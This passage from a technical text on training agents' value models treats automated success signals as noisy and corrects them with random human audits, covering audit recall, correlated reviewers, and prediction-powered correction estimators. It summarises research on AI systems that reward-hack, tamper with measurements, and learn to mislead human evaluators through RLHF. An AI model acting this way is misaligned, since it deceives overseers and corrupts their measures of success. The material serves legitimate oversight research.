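The pilot audit described earlier rejected 14 of 110 passes, or 12.7 percent. If the audit has a recall of 0.7 and a wrongful rejection rate of 0.05, the corrected share of false passes is 11.9 percent, or about 13 episodes. The correction hardly changes the total, but the individual labels are much less accurate than that small change suggests. Of the 14 rejected episodes, about 9 are false passes and 5 are true successes, and the audit missed another 4 false passes. A foresight model would learn from both the wrongly rejected successes and the missed false passes.

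The developer can get known successes by running reference solutions. For known false passes, the developer can replay exploits that earlier audits confirmed, as Zheng and colleagues did, or plant shortcuts in tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants them in machine-learning tasks, and its two AI judges attributed the improvement to an illegitimate shortcut in 57.1 percent of runs on average. Reviewers know where to look for a planted shortcut, but someone still has to confirm that the agent used it before the run can serve as a known case.

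Would a second reviewer solve the recall problem? If two reviewers each catch 70 percent of false passes and their misses are independent, both miss one with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, so together they catch 91 percent. But reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases. If $\varphi$ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss is

$$0.09 + 0.21\,\varphi$$

With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing and the pair still catches 70 percent.

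*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this kind of correlation among language models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two auditors' misses were as correlated as these models' errors, the auditors would together catch about 83 percent of false passes instead of 91.

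The same study estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is their average error correlation. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Auditing is a different task, so the correlation may differ, but nine AI reviewers who agree shouldn't count as nine separate confirmations.

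Correlated misses also inflate a common estimate of recall that doesn't require known cases. Suppose two reviewers audit the same episodes, which contain 100 false passes, and each catches 70. If their misses were independent, they would share about 49 catches, and the usual estimate of the total would be $70\times70/49=100$. With a correlation of 0.39, they would share about 57. The estimated total would fall to 86, and each reviewer's recall would appear to be 81 percent instead of 70.

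### An audited label is still a proxy

Even a careful audit measures only what the reviewers defined, had time to check and could understand. The bill-splitting function could meet its written definition and still be too slow for the shop that uses it. An agent that learns from reviewers' judgments may also learn to produce work whose faults reviewers don't notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings or an automatic imitation of them. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models fitted to human judgments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people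 in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers had reliable answers for comparison. Evaluators approved more of the trained models' work, although its correctness barely improved, and they accepted more of the wrong outputs:

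| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of wrong programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70 to 52 percent. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the drop. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterward, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, and the code was harder to read.

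Later work cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the stories. A model trained this way can only learn to make its answers sound right. When the researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared.

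They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the programming setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often standard training produces misleading work, though they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is still good evidence that quick reviews miss a lot, because evaluators with ten minutes and the ability to run code accepted nearly 30 percent of wrong programs even before training.

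Recall on known, planted faults may be much higher than recall on faults that arise during training. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model they trained themselves.

### When reviewers can label only the easy episodes

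Reviewers may be unable to judge some episodes, however long they spend. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation. In measurement tampering, an AI system interferes with several measurements at once so that they all indicate a good outcome that did not occur. The paper uses a small trusted set, in which every measurement matches the real outcome, and a larger untrusted set, in which some good measurements result from tampering. It calls those cases "fake positives", and they correspond to false passes here.

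The trusted set contains no tampering because overseers include only episodes whose actions they understand well enough to rule out tampering. They can't label a few tampered episodes from the untrusted set, because by assumption they don't understand what happened in them.

In every trusted episode, good measurements and real success occur together. A foresight model that predicts good measurements therefore fits the trusted labels as well as one that predicts real success, and you can't tell from the labels alone which one the model has learned to predict.

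Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test whether a detector could still make the distinction. In the simplest, short Python programs protect a diamond in a vault or steal it, and three measurements check whether the diamond is still there. A program can remove the diamond and rewrite the function that reports the vault's contents. The training data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which were fake positives. In a more realistic dataset, the measurements were test results for functions written by AI or humans, and the trusted set contained only functions of up to four lines.

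The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a real success above a fake positive. Four techniques beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. One of them, which looked for signs of tampering that the model had learned from cases where the measurements disagreed, also did best on a set of invented stories about AI systems deceiving auditors, though it was far from perfect. None of the techniques clearly beat the baselines on the functions. The models were small, and the researchers constructed the tampering themselves, so these results don't show how well a current model would do.

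A random audit puts a developer in a better position than Roger and colleagues assume, because the sample will include some false passes and reviewers will recognize many of them. That advantage doesn't extend to episodes the reviewers can't understand. If most undecided verdicts come from one kind of task, the audited labels provide little information about exploits in those tasks.

### AI auditors

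Language models can read far more logs than people can, and they do well on obvious cases. Gabor and colleagues gave models the problem and the agent's final code and asked whether the solution was legitimate. On problems with clear rules, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known cheating. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases, and people only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged.

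Subtler cases are much harder to detect. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, collected 517 synthetic coding conversations, 249 of them honest, and had software engineers check them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged one conversation at a time. This score averages performance on the hacked and honest classes, so it isn't the share of hacks found. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no honest conversations but missed most of the hacks. Newer models may do better.

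Detectors had more trouble with hacks that depended on intent or context, such as misuse of leaked information, than with mechanical ones, such as edited tests. They also gave too much weight to the user's approval of a solution and the agent's open description of its shortcut, and often judged the work honest when either was present. An auditor should therefore receive the written definition of success and the results of the clean rebuild, and should not treat the agent's explanation as evidence of success.

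GPT-5.2's score rose to 63 percent when it received a group of conversations together and could compare them. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes an audit that compared runs to find ones that earned an unusually high reward with little work. The audit confirmed 4 hacks among 4,352 runs. All four were on the same task, so the developers could see which task to repair, though the audit may have missed other hacks.

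An AI auditor's opinion should not replace a check that someone can run. Rajan asked a language model whether newly written tests would block specific exploits. Of the 42 tests that had already passed on the reference fix and that the model judged effective, 16 failed to block the exploit when Rajan ran them. In the audit of training data, Rajan therefore flagged patches using differences found by running code, and allowed the AI reviewer only to dismiss flags. This reduces the number of wrongly flagged patches, but it can't catch a bad patch that the execution check missed.

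Comparing a model's answers over the course of training can reveal habits that no single answer shows. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, an environment for studying reward hacking. One AI judge scores answers for quality, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight setups. Because they recorded the two scores separately, they could estimate when hacking began.

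The researchers then gave an AI agent the training logs, including the answers and total scores but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, counted how often the feature appeared, and searched for the point where it became common. It found hacking in all six runs. Four of its estimated starting points fell within the researchers' reference intervals, and the other two were five and six steps early. A simpler monitor that used the same language model but judged sampled steps separately missed three of the six runs. Giving that monitor the scores did not fix this.

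The log-reading agent cost about 5 cents per run, so a developer could use it widely to decide which period of training people should examine. But it doesn't label individual episodes. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises a false alarm on a clean run. The shortcuts also left repeated words or formats that a program could count, which many exploits in code don't.

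An AI auditor can accept an agent's wrong solution because it lacks the same knowledge the agent lacked. This is more likely if both come from the same base model, but using another company's model does not guarantee independence. Deshpande and colleagues' three best detectors came from different companies and still agreed on 90.9 percent of cases, even though they were often wrong. Auditors also fail together if they all rely on a transcript that omits the decisive event. If developers train the agent on an auditor's verdicts, the agent can learn which exploits that auditor accepts.

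The developer can find some of this overlap by checking, on known cases, whether the AI auditor misses the same false passes as the automated signal or another AI auditor. For exploits nobody has cataloged, people need to audit a random sample of the episodes the AI auditor cleared, using the clean rebuild and records the agent can't reach.

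## Use a few audited labels to correct many automated ones

Suppose a developer has 10,000 finished episodes, all with automated labels, and time to audit 200 of them. Fitting the foresight model to only the 200 audited episodes would avoid the automated signal's errors, but 200 episodes can't cover all the situations and actions an agent meets. Four methods combine the two kinds of label. The two actions from the earlier example show how well each method works. The setup action has an automated value of 0.9 and a true value of 0.1, while the honest action has a value of 0.6 by both measures.

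### Replace the label wherever an audit exists

The simplest method is to use the audited label for every episode that has one, use the automated label for the rest, and fit the foresight model as usual.

This corrects only the audited false passes. If auditors check 2 percent of episodes and recognize every false pass among them, the setup action's average label falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.884. The developer would have to audit more than 37.5 percent of the episodes containing the setup action for the honest action to score higher.

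Collecting more episodes at the same audit rate doesn't fix the bias. In *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied the same rule on a dataset labeled mostly by an existing model, with trusted labels for the rest. They proved that in some cases the bias never disappears, however large both parts grow.

The developer could give audited episodes extra weight. In one variant that Zhu and colleagues mention, the trusted labels together count as much as the whole dataset. Each audited episode would then count 50 times, and the setup action's average label would fall to about 0.50. That is low enough to rank the honest action first but still five times the true value.

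### Keep only episodes on which two sources agree

A second method adds another cheap label instead of relying on audits:

1. Label every episode a second time, using a source that is unlikely to share the automated signal's weaknesses, such as an AI auditor.
2. Discard every episode on which the two labels differ.
3. Fit the foresight model to the remaining episodes.

Alibaba's Qwen team tested this kind of filter on mathematics problems in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The team trained process reward models, which predict whether each step of a written solution is correct. Their automated labels came from rollouts, in which a language model completed the solution eight times from a given step. The step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the known answer. A 72-billion-parameter language model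 produced a second set of labels by checking each step. Of 860,000 solutions, the team kept the ones where both methods put the error at the same step, which was about 40 percent.

They tested how well the resulting models could find the first wrong step in solutions that people had checked. The score combines accuracy on solutions with a wrong step and accuracy on solutions without one.

| Source of training labels | Solutions | Average score |
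|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, from an older public dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, from the team's own dataset | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Language model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, from a public dataset | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The filtered data clearly beat the rollout labels and did about as well as the judge's labels. Filtering by agreement between the two sources therefore reduced the amount of training data but didn't produce a better model than the judge's labels alone. Human labels gave the best results and used the fewest solutions, though the problems also differed. The team later filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million, and the 7-billion-parameter model it released scored 73.5.

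The ranking reversed when the researchers used the models to choose the best of eight answers to a problem. The model trained on the researchers' own rollout labels averaged 65.9 percent accuracy, compared with 65.3 percent for the judge's labels and 64.9 percent for human labels. All three did slightly worse than taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model should estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which is what rollouts measure. A foresight model is a value model, so much of what researchers call noise in rollout labels is not an error for it.

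*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with rollouts that label a mistaken step as correct because the model later notices the mistake and still gets the right answer. It uses a language model to look for these self-corrections and counts those rollouts as failures, which raised the average score on the same error-finding test from 30.4 to 44.3. A foresight model shouldn't learn from labels changed this way, because an agent that usually recovers from a mistake does have a high chance of success.

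*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the success rate after a step by the model's success rate on the whole problem, and caps the result at 1. If an agent solves a task 40 percent of the time and its chance is still 40 percent after a step, the label is 1. That makes sense if the label means the step did no damage, but a foresight model should predict 0.4. The full method raised the score for process reward models from 19.9 to 59.1, using rollouts from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

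In a third study, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues used problems that include images. Their dataset normally marks a step as correct if even 1 of 16 rollouts succeeds. They found that "correct" labels based on so few successes act like wrong labels. Training on a tenth of the data worked as well as training on all 565,000 solutions when they selected solutions that mixed correct and incorrect steps and had reliable labels for the correct ones. A foresight model can avoid this problem by training on the success rate of 1/16 instead of rounding it up to 1.

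Another part of Xie and colleagues' method could make exploits look even better. After training a model, they find the labels that differ from its predictions by more than a threshold, replace them with those predictions, and train again. This raised their score further, to 57.4. But a foresight model fitted to the automated signal predicts 0.9 for the setup action. The 90 percent of episodes labeled 1 are close enough to that prediction to keep their labels, while the 10 percent labeled 0 are changed to 0.9, which raises the average label from 0.9 to 0.99. The rule assumes that wrong labels are rare exceptions to a pattern the model has learned correctly, but most of the setup action's labels are false passes.

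One of the Qwen results does apply to false passes. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 521 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A model trained on the older public rollout labels found the error in 3.8 percent of cases, averaged across four problem sets. The released model of the same size, trained on the filtered data, found it in 53.9 percent. The released model also had more than three times as much training data, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. Still, a second source can expose false passes if it examines how the agent got the result.

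Filtering cannot remove a false pass that both sources accept. It also discards detected exploits instead of recording them as failures, which makes the setup action look better than it is.

### Estimate average error rates and invert them

A third method uses the audits to estimate how often the automated signal is wrong, then reverses that effect during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, call their version gold loss correction. For passes and failures it works as follows:

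1. Train a network on the automated labels alone, so that it predicts the automated label for any episode.
2. Run this network on the audited successes and average its predictions, then do the same for the audited failures. The two averages estimate how often the signal passes a success and how often it passes a failure.
3. Train a new network to predict the true outcome. For each unaudited episode, use the estimated rates to convert its prediction into the probability of an automated pass, and compare that with the actual automated label.
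4. For each audited episode, compare the new network's prediction directly with the audited label.

The conversion in step 3 is the earlier formula for random errors, where $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate. Training the new network this way has the effect of solving that formula for the true value:

$$Q=\frac{\hat{Q}-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes an earlier method that explicitly inverts a matrix of error rates and multiplies the loss by the result.

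Hendrycks and colleagues tested gold loss correction on images and text whose labels they had deliberately corrupted. On a set of images in ten categories, they varied the share of trusted labels from 5 to 25 percent and the corruption of the rest from none to total. The average error was 42.6 percent without correction, 29.4 percent with the trusted labels alone, and 6.9 percent with gold loss correction. In these tests, the chance of a wrong label depended only on an image's true category, which is the case the method handles best.

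Exploits don't follow that rule. Suppose that 55 percent of all episodes truly succeed, 5 percent are false passes, and the remaining 40 percent are failures that the signal scores correctly. The false passes are 5 of the 45 percent that truly fail, so the average false-positive rate is 0.05/0.45, or 11.1 percent. With no wrongly rejected successes, the correction gives

$$\text{setup action: }\frac{0.9-0.111}{1-0.111}\approx 0.89\qquad\text{honest action: }\frac{0.6-0.111}{1-0.111}= 0.55$$

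The setup action's value falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, while the honest action's value falls from a correct 0.60 to 0.55, so the gap between them grows. More audits would make the estimate of the average rate more precise, but they could not reverse the ranking, because the formula subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same number. With 2 percent of episodes audited and the usual log loss, Step 4 would help only a little, lowering the setup action's value to about 0.87.

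The method fails here because the errors are concentrated after the setup action. Of every 100 episodes with that action, 90 truly fail and the signal passes 80 of those, so the false-positive rate is 89 percent instead of 11 percent. The formula would give the correct value of 0.1 if it used the 89 percent rate, but the developer would need to estimate that rate separately for the setup action.

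*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a similar method for language models that grade other models. The method includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and one version lets those rates differ between groups of outputs. That version could work for an exploit the developer already knows about, since the episodes containing it could form their own group, but the developer can't define such a group for an unknown exploit.

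### Add an estimated correction

The fourth method doesn't need to know where the errors are. It starts with the automated label and adds a correction whenever an audit finds a different result. Let $R$ be the automated label, $A$ the audited label, $Z$ an indicator that is 1 if someone audited the episode and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ the probability of auditing it. The label for training is

$$\tilde{Y}=R+\frac{Z}{\alpha}\,(A-R)$$

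The procedure is:

1. Give each episode an audit probability and record it.
2. Select the episodes to audit with a random draw that uses those probabilities.
3. Audit the selected episodes and calculate $\tilde{Y}$ for every episode.
4. Fit the foresight model to these labels with squared error.

With an audit probability of 2 percent, each correction counts 50 times:

| Episode | Automated label | Audited label | Training label |
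|---|---|---|---|
| Not audited, pass | 1 | none | 1 |
| Not audited, failure | 0 | none | 0 |
| Audited, both labels agree | 0 or 1 | same | unchanged |
| Audited, false pass | 1 | 0 | −49 |
| Audited, wrongly rejected success | 0 | 1 | 50 |

For every false pass that is audited, an average of 49 others are not audited and still have a label of 1. The audited one gets a label of −49, which is impossible as a probability but brings the average over all 50 to 0, as it should be.

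The first method is the same formula without the division by $\alpha$. Zhu and colleagues likewise point out that the loss in their version differs from that of ordinary self-training only in the weight on two terms.

#### Why partial auditing adds no bias

Take an episode with a particular automated label and a particular label that an audit would give. Its audit probability is $\alpha$, so $Z$ averages $\alpha$ over the random draw. Therefore

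$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{Y}\mid R,A]=R+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha}(A-R)=A$$

This holds for every episode, so it also holds for the average over all episodes with the same situation and action:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{Y}\mid s,a]=\mathbb{E}[A\mid s,a]$$

The average training label equals the average label that auditing every episode would give. With perfect audits, the average label for the setup action is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The proof holds no matter how often the automated signal is wrong or which episodes it gets wrong.

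The proof doesn't guarantee that the auditors are right. With an audit recall of 0.7, they recognize 0.56 of the 0.8 in false passes, so the average label is 0.34. The 0.24 they miss stays in the foresight model's predictions however many episodes the developer audits. In this example the honest action still scores higher, as it would with any recall above 0.375. But a high average recall won't help if auditors rarely recognize this particular exploit.

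Statisticians have long used this approach for surveys and medical studies with missing data. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it for datasets where a machine-learning model supplies most of the measurements, and gave confidence intervals that are valid whichever model is used. Zhu and colleagues derived the same estimate for a simple average and called their method doubly robust. In causal inference, where the term comes from, a doubly robust estimate is correct if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. Here the developer sets the audit probabilities, so they are known, and the estimate is correct even if the automated signal is poor.

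The audited episodes need to be drawn at random. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the method on housing data. All of them gave biased estimates when the chance of a missing label depended on the label itself, and so did using only the trusted labels. This could happen in an audit if reviewers leave hard episodes undecided and those episodes are more often exploits.

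Audit probabilities may differ between episodes as long as the formula uses each episode's own probability and none is zero. If the developer uses early audits to choose later ones, the weights must account for the earlier rounds. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) weights each audit by the probability that applied in its round, adjusted for the chance that earlier rounds did not select the episode. Its results require every probability to stay above a fixed minimum.

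#### How much noise the correction adds

The price of this method is noise. The training label varies because episodes differ and because the audit draw is random. Its variance is the sum of the two effects:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{Y})=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[(A-R)^2]$$

The fraction $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is the variance of $Z/\alpha$, and it equals 49 at a 2 percent audit rate. Since both labels are 0 or 1, $\mathbb{E}[(A-R)^2]$ is the share of episodes on which they disagree.

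In the population with 55 percent true successes and 5 percent false passes, the audited label has a variance of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. If auditors find every false pass, the correction adds 49 × 0.05 = 2.45, for a total variance of about 2.7 per episode. If the developer used only the audited labels, it would have 2 percent as many, and the comparable variance would be 0.2475/0.02, or about 12.4.

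These figures give the average success rate over 10,000 episodes a standard error of 1.6 percentage points with the correction and 3.5 points with the 200 audited labels alone. Getting the same precision from audited labels alone would take about 4.6 times as many of them.

The correction beats audited labels alone when the disagreement rate is lower than the variance of the audited label. In the whole population, the disagreement rate is 0.05, far below the variance of 0.25. For the setup action, however, the disagreement rate is 0.80, and the audited label has a variance of only 0.09 because nearly every episode fails. The correction still gives an unbiased value for the setup action, but its variance is 39.3 per episode, almost nine times the 4.5 from audited labels alone.

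*PPI++* (2023) describes how to adjust for unhelpful automated labels with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much they contribute, from 0 (audited labels only) to 1 (the full correction). The estimate is unbiased at any weight. The best weight depends on how closely the automated and audited labels vary together. In the example, it is about 0.9 for the whole population and about 0.1 for the setup action, so a single weight chosen for all episodes would suit the honest ones but leave the setup action's estimate very noisy.

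### What changes when the labels train a neural network

A foresight model has to estimate a separate value for every situation and action, many of which appear only once. The proof carries over in part. For a network with parameters $\theta$ and squared error, the gradient for one episode is

$$2\,\bigl(Q_\theta(s,a)-\tilde{Y}\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

The label is only subtracted in the gradient, so we can replace it with its average. For any fixed $\theta$, the average gradient is the same as if every example were audited.

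But training doesn't keep $\theta$ fixed. A large network that sees the same episodes many times can memorize their labels. It could learn a very low value for the one audited false pass and 1 for the 49 unaudited ones, so the errors would never cancel. Ding and colleagues report that process reward models quickly overfit noisy labels. To limit this, the developer can make few passes over the data and stop training when the error on a separate set of audited episodes begins to rise.

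Restricting the labels to the range from 0 to 1 would turn −49 into 0 and 50 into 1. That is the same as the first method, so the setup action would return to 0.884. With log loss, the usual choice for predicting probabilities, a single audited episode can dominate training, because the loss for a label of −49 falls without limit as the prediction approaches 0. Squared error has a minimum for any label.

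Rare actions are a harder problem. Suppose the setup action appears in 100 episodes, of which 80 are false passes. At a 2 percent audit rate, the audit has a 20 percent chance of selecting none of the 80, which leaves the average label at 0.9. With one audited false pass the average is 0.4, and with two it is −0.1. These results average 0.1 only over many repetitions. A network can do better by learning from similar episodes, so an audited exploit in one task may lower the predicted value of the same trick in another, but it can also lower the predicted value of honest steps that look similar.

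*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) adapts the correction to training in small batches. For each batch, the method draws some trusted and some automatically labeled examples and computes the corrected gradient, adjusting $\lambda$ as training proceeds. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *ABC-Align* that no number of automated labels can bring the variance of any such unbiased gradient below an amount proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trusted labels in the batch, unless the two kinds of gradient are perfectly correlated.

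Their own method lowers the noise by accepting some bias. It gives the trusted gradient a weight $a$ between 0 and 1, and a fraction $1-a$ of the automated labels' bias remains. With plentiful automated labels, the best weight is

$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias and $S/n$ is the lowest variance an unbiased method could reach. Frankel and colleagues tested this with scarce human feedback, training reward models and language models of up to 3 billion parameters, and it outperformed earlier ways of combining the two kinds of label. These experiments come closest to fitting a foresight model with the fourth method, but they did not involve exploits that an agent had learned.

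The trade could be bad for exploits. The formula uses the average bias, which is small when exploits are rare, even if the bias for one action is very large. If you apply the formula to a simple average in the example population, $B$ is 0.05 and $S$ is about 0.046. With 20 audits in a batch, $a$ is about 0.52 and the setup action's average label is 0.48. With 5 audits, $a$ falls to about 0.21 and the label rises to 0.73, so the setup action again scores higher than the honest one.

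Reusing audits can also bias the result. Song and colleagues show that if the same trusted labels both train the predictor and correct it, the predictor's errors look too small and the confidence intervals are too narrow. Automated tests don't have this problem, because nobody fits them to the audits. But a developer who uses audited episodes to improve an AI auditor needs other audited episodes to correct that auditor's labels. One solution is to split the audits in half, improve one version of the auditor with each half, and correct each version's labels with the half it wasn't improved on.

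### How much a weak judge can save

Could a better way of combining the labels reduce the number of audits much further? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for estimating a model's average score. They assume that the true score and the cheap judge's score are each 0 or 1, that the trusted labels come from a uniform random sample, and that the method is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the outputs. Under these conditions, no method beats the fourth one with its best weight $\lambda$. The gain, measured as the factor by which the cheap scores multiply the value of the trusted labels, is at most

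$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule of thumb: the number of trusted labels needed falls by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. In the example population $\rho^2$ is 0.81, so the developer needs up to 81 percent fewer audits, a gain of 5.4. In the earlier pilot audit of 200 episodes, where the signal was wrong 12 percent of the time, $\rho^2$ is 0.58 and the gain is at most 2.4.

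The best-known result also assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Under that assumption, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the trusted labels, however many scores it supplies. For an automated signal that scores an agent, the limit applies when the signal's error rate is at least as high as the agent's failure rate. A signal that is wrong 12 percent of the time meets this condition if the agent truly succeeds in at least 88 percent of episodes.

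The gain can shrink well before then. If the agent in the example improved until it truly succeeded in 90 percent of episodes, with false passes still at 5 percent, the maximum gain would fall from 5.4 to 1.9. The signal would be wrong just as often, but its mistakes would make up a larger share of the failures because there would be fewer failures.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible gains for language models from 2024. On multiple-choice questions, the gain exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often far below 2. Letting the judge give probabilities raised the gain, but it stayed below 2 when the judged model was stronger than the judge.

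A developer can exceed the factor-of-two limit if checking is much easier than doing the task, as it often is for code with good tests. The proof also doesn't cover biased methods such as Frankel and colleagues'. Sampling each group of episodes separately may help too, although the limit of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ still applies within each group. For episodes that contain the setup action, $\rho^2$ is only 0.012, so the automated labels can improve the estimate of that action's value by only about 1 percent. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how many of those episodes someone audits.

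## Decide how many episodes to audit, and which

How many audits a developer can afford depends mostly on reviewers' time. Let $N$ be the number of episodes, $\alpha$ the audit rate, $h$ the hours one audit takes, $w$ the hourly cost of a reviewer, and $d$ the share of audits that a second reviewer repeats. Then

$$\text{cost}=N\,\alpha\,h\,w\,(1+d)$$

Suppose training produces 100,000 episodes, and each audit takes one hour and costs $100. Auditing every episode would cost $10 million. Auditing 2 percent, or 2,000 episodes, would cost $200,000 and take one reviewer about a year of full-time work. If second reviewers repeat a fifth of the audits, the total cost rises to $240,000.

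An hour per audit may be too short for some kinds of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) had experienced professionals grade AI models' work on office tasks from 44 occupations. Grading one piece of work took 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the time an expert needed to do the task. The paper valued that time at $86 using median wages, but notes that professionals this experienced probably cost more. 2,000 audits would cost $172,000 at $86 each, or about $363,000 at 109 minutes each and $100 an hour. The graders judged quality but did not rebuild the work or search for exploits, so a full audit could take longer.

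The precision of overall figures depends more on the number of audits than on the fraction of episodes audited. If 5 percent of episodes are false passes, 2,000 random audits estimate that share with a standard error of half a percentage point, whether the run has 100,000 episodes or 10 million. A developer with a longer run can therefore audit a smaller fraction of it.

### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

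Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a labeling budget between cheap and careful labels. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers. A much smaller model supplied weak labels at a notional price of $0.10, and correct labels cost $1. The larger model trained on the weak labels first and then on a separate set of correct ones. The researchers tried different mixes at each budget and recorded the most accurate:

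| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels in the best mix | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Accuracy when choosing uncertain cases for correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose divide these budgets into three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, up to about $65 here, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish training, so it does better buying weak labels. In the mixed regime, the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, and correct labels improve it further. In the quality-dominant regime, the developer can afford enough correct labels to do without weak ones.

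The percentages in the table are shares of labels, not of spending. At $257, weak labels make up 90 percent of the best mix but only about half of the spending. At $1,025, correct labels account for about 96 percent of the spending.

The fifth column comes from a version that bought correct labels for the questions on which the partly trained model was least certain. This added two percentage points at $257 and nothing at the other budgets. Model size mattered more. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 to 1,024 correct labels were enough to bring out most of the 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but they did not reliably do this for the 8-billion-parameter model. A larger foresight model might likewise need fewer audits if it can already recognize good work.

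The main limit of this study is that the errors in its weak labels were accidental, since no agent was searching for questions the small model would mislabel. More labels with accidental errors can still help, but more automated labels can't correct the value of a setup action. The prices also differ, because automated labels already exist for every finished episode. A developer saves nothing by using fewer of them and only has to decide how many audits to add.

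*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) gives each item a probability of receiving each kind of label, chosen to minimize the variance of the final estimate at a given expected cost. A developer could use the same approach to divide episodes between quick reviews and full audits. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses partial labels from specialists who can rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. If each question has four options, the model is right half the time, and each partial label rules out one wrong answer at random, it takes five times as many partial labels as full labels to measure the model's accuracy equally precisely. Partial labels are then worth buying only if each costs less than a fifth as much as a full label.

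### When an exploit is too rare to find

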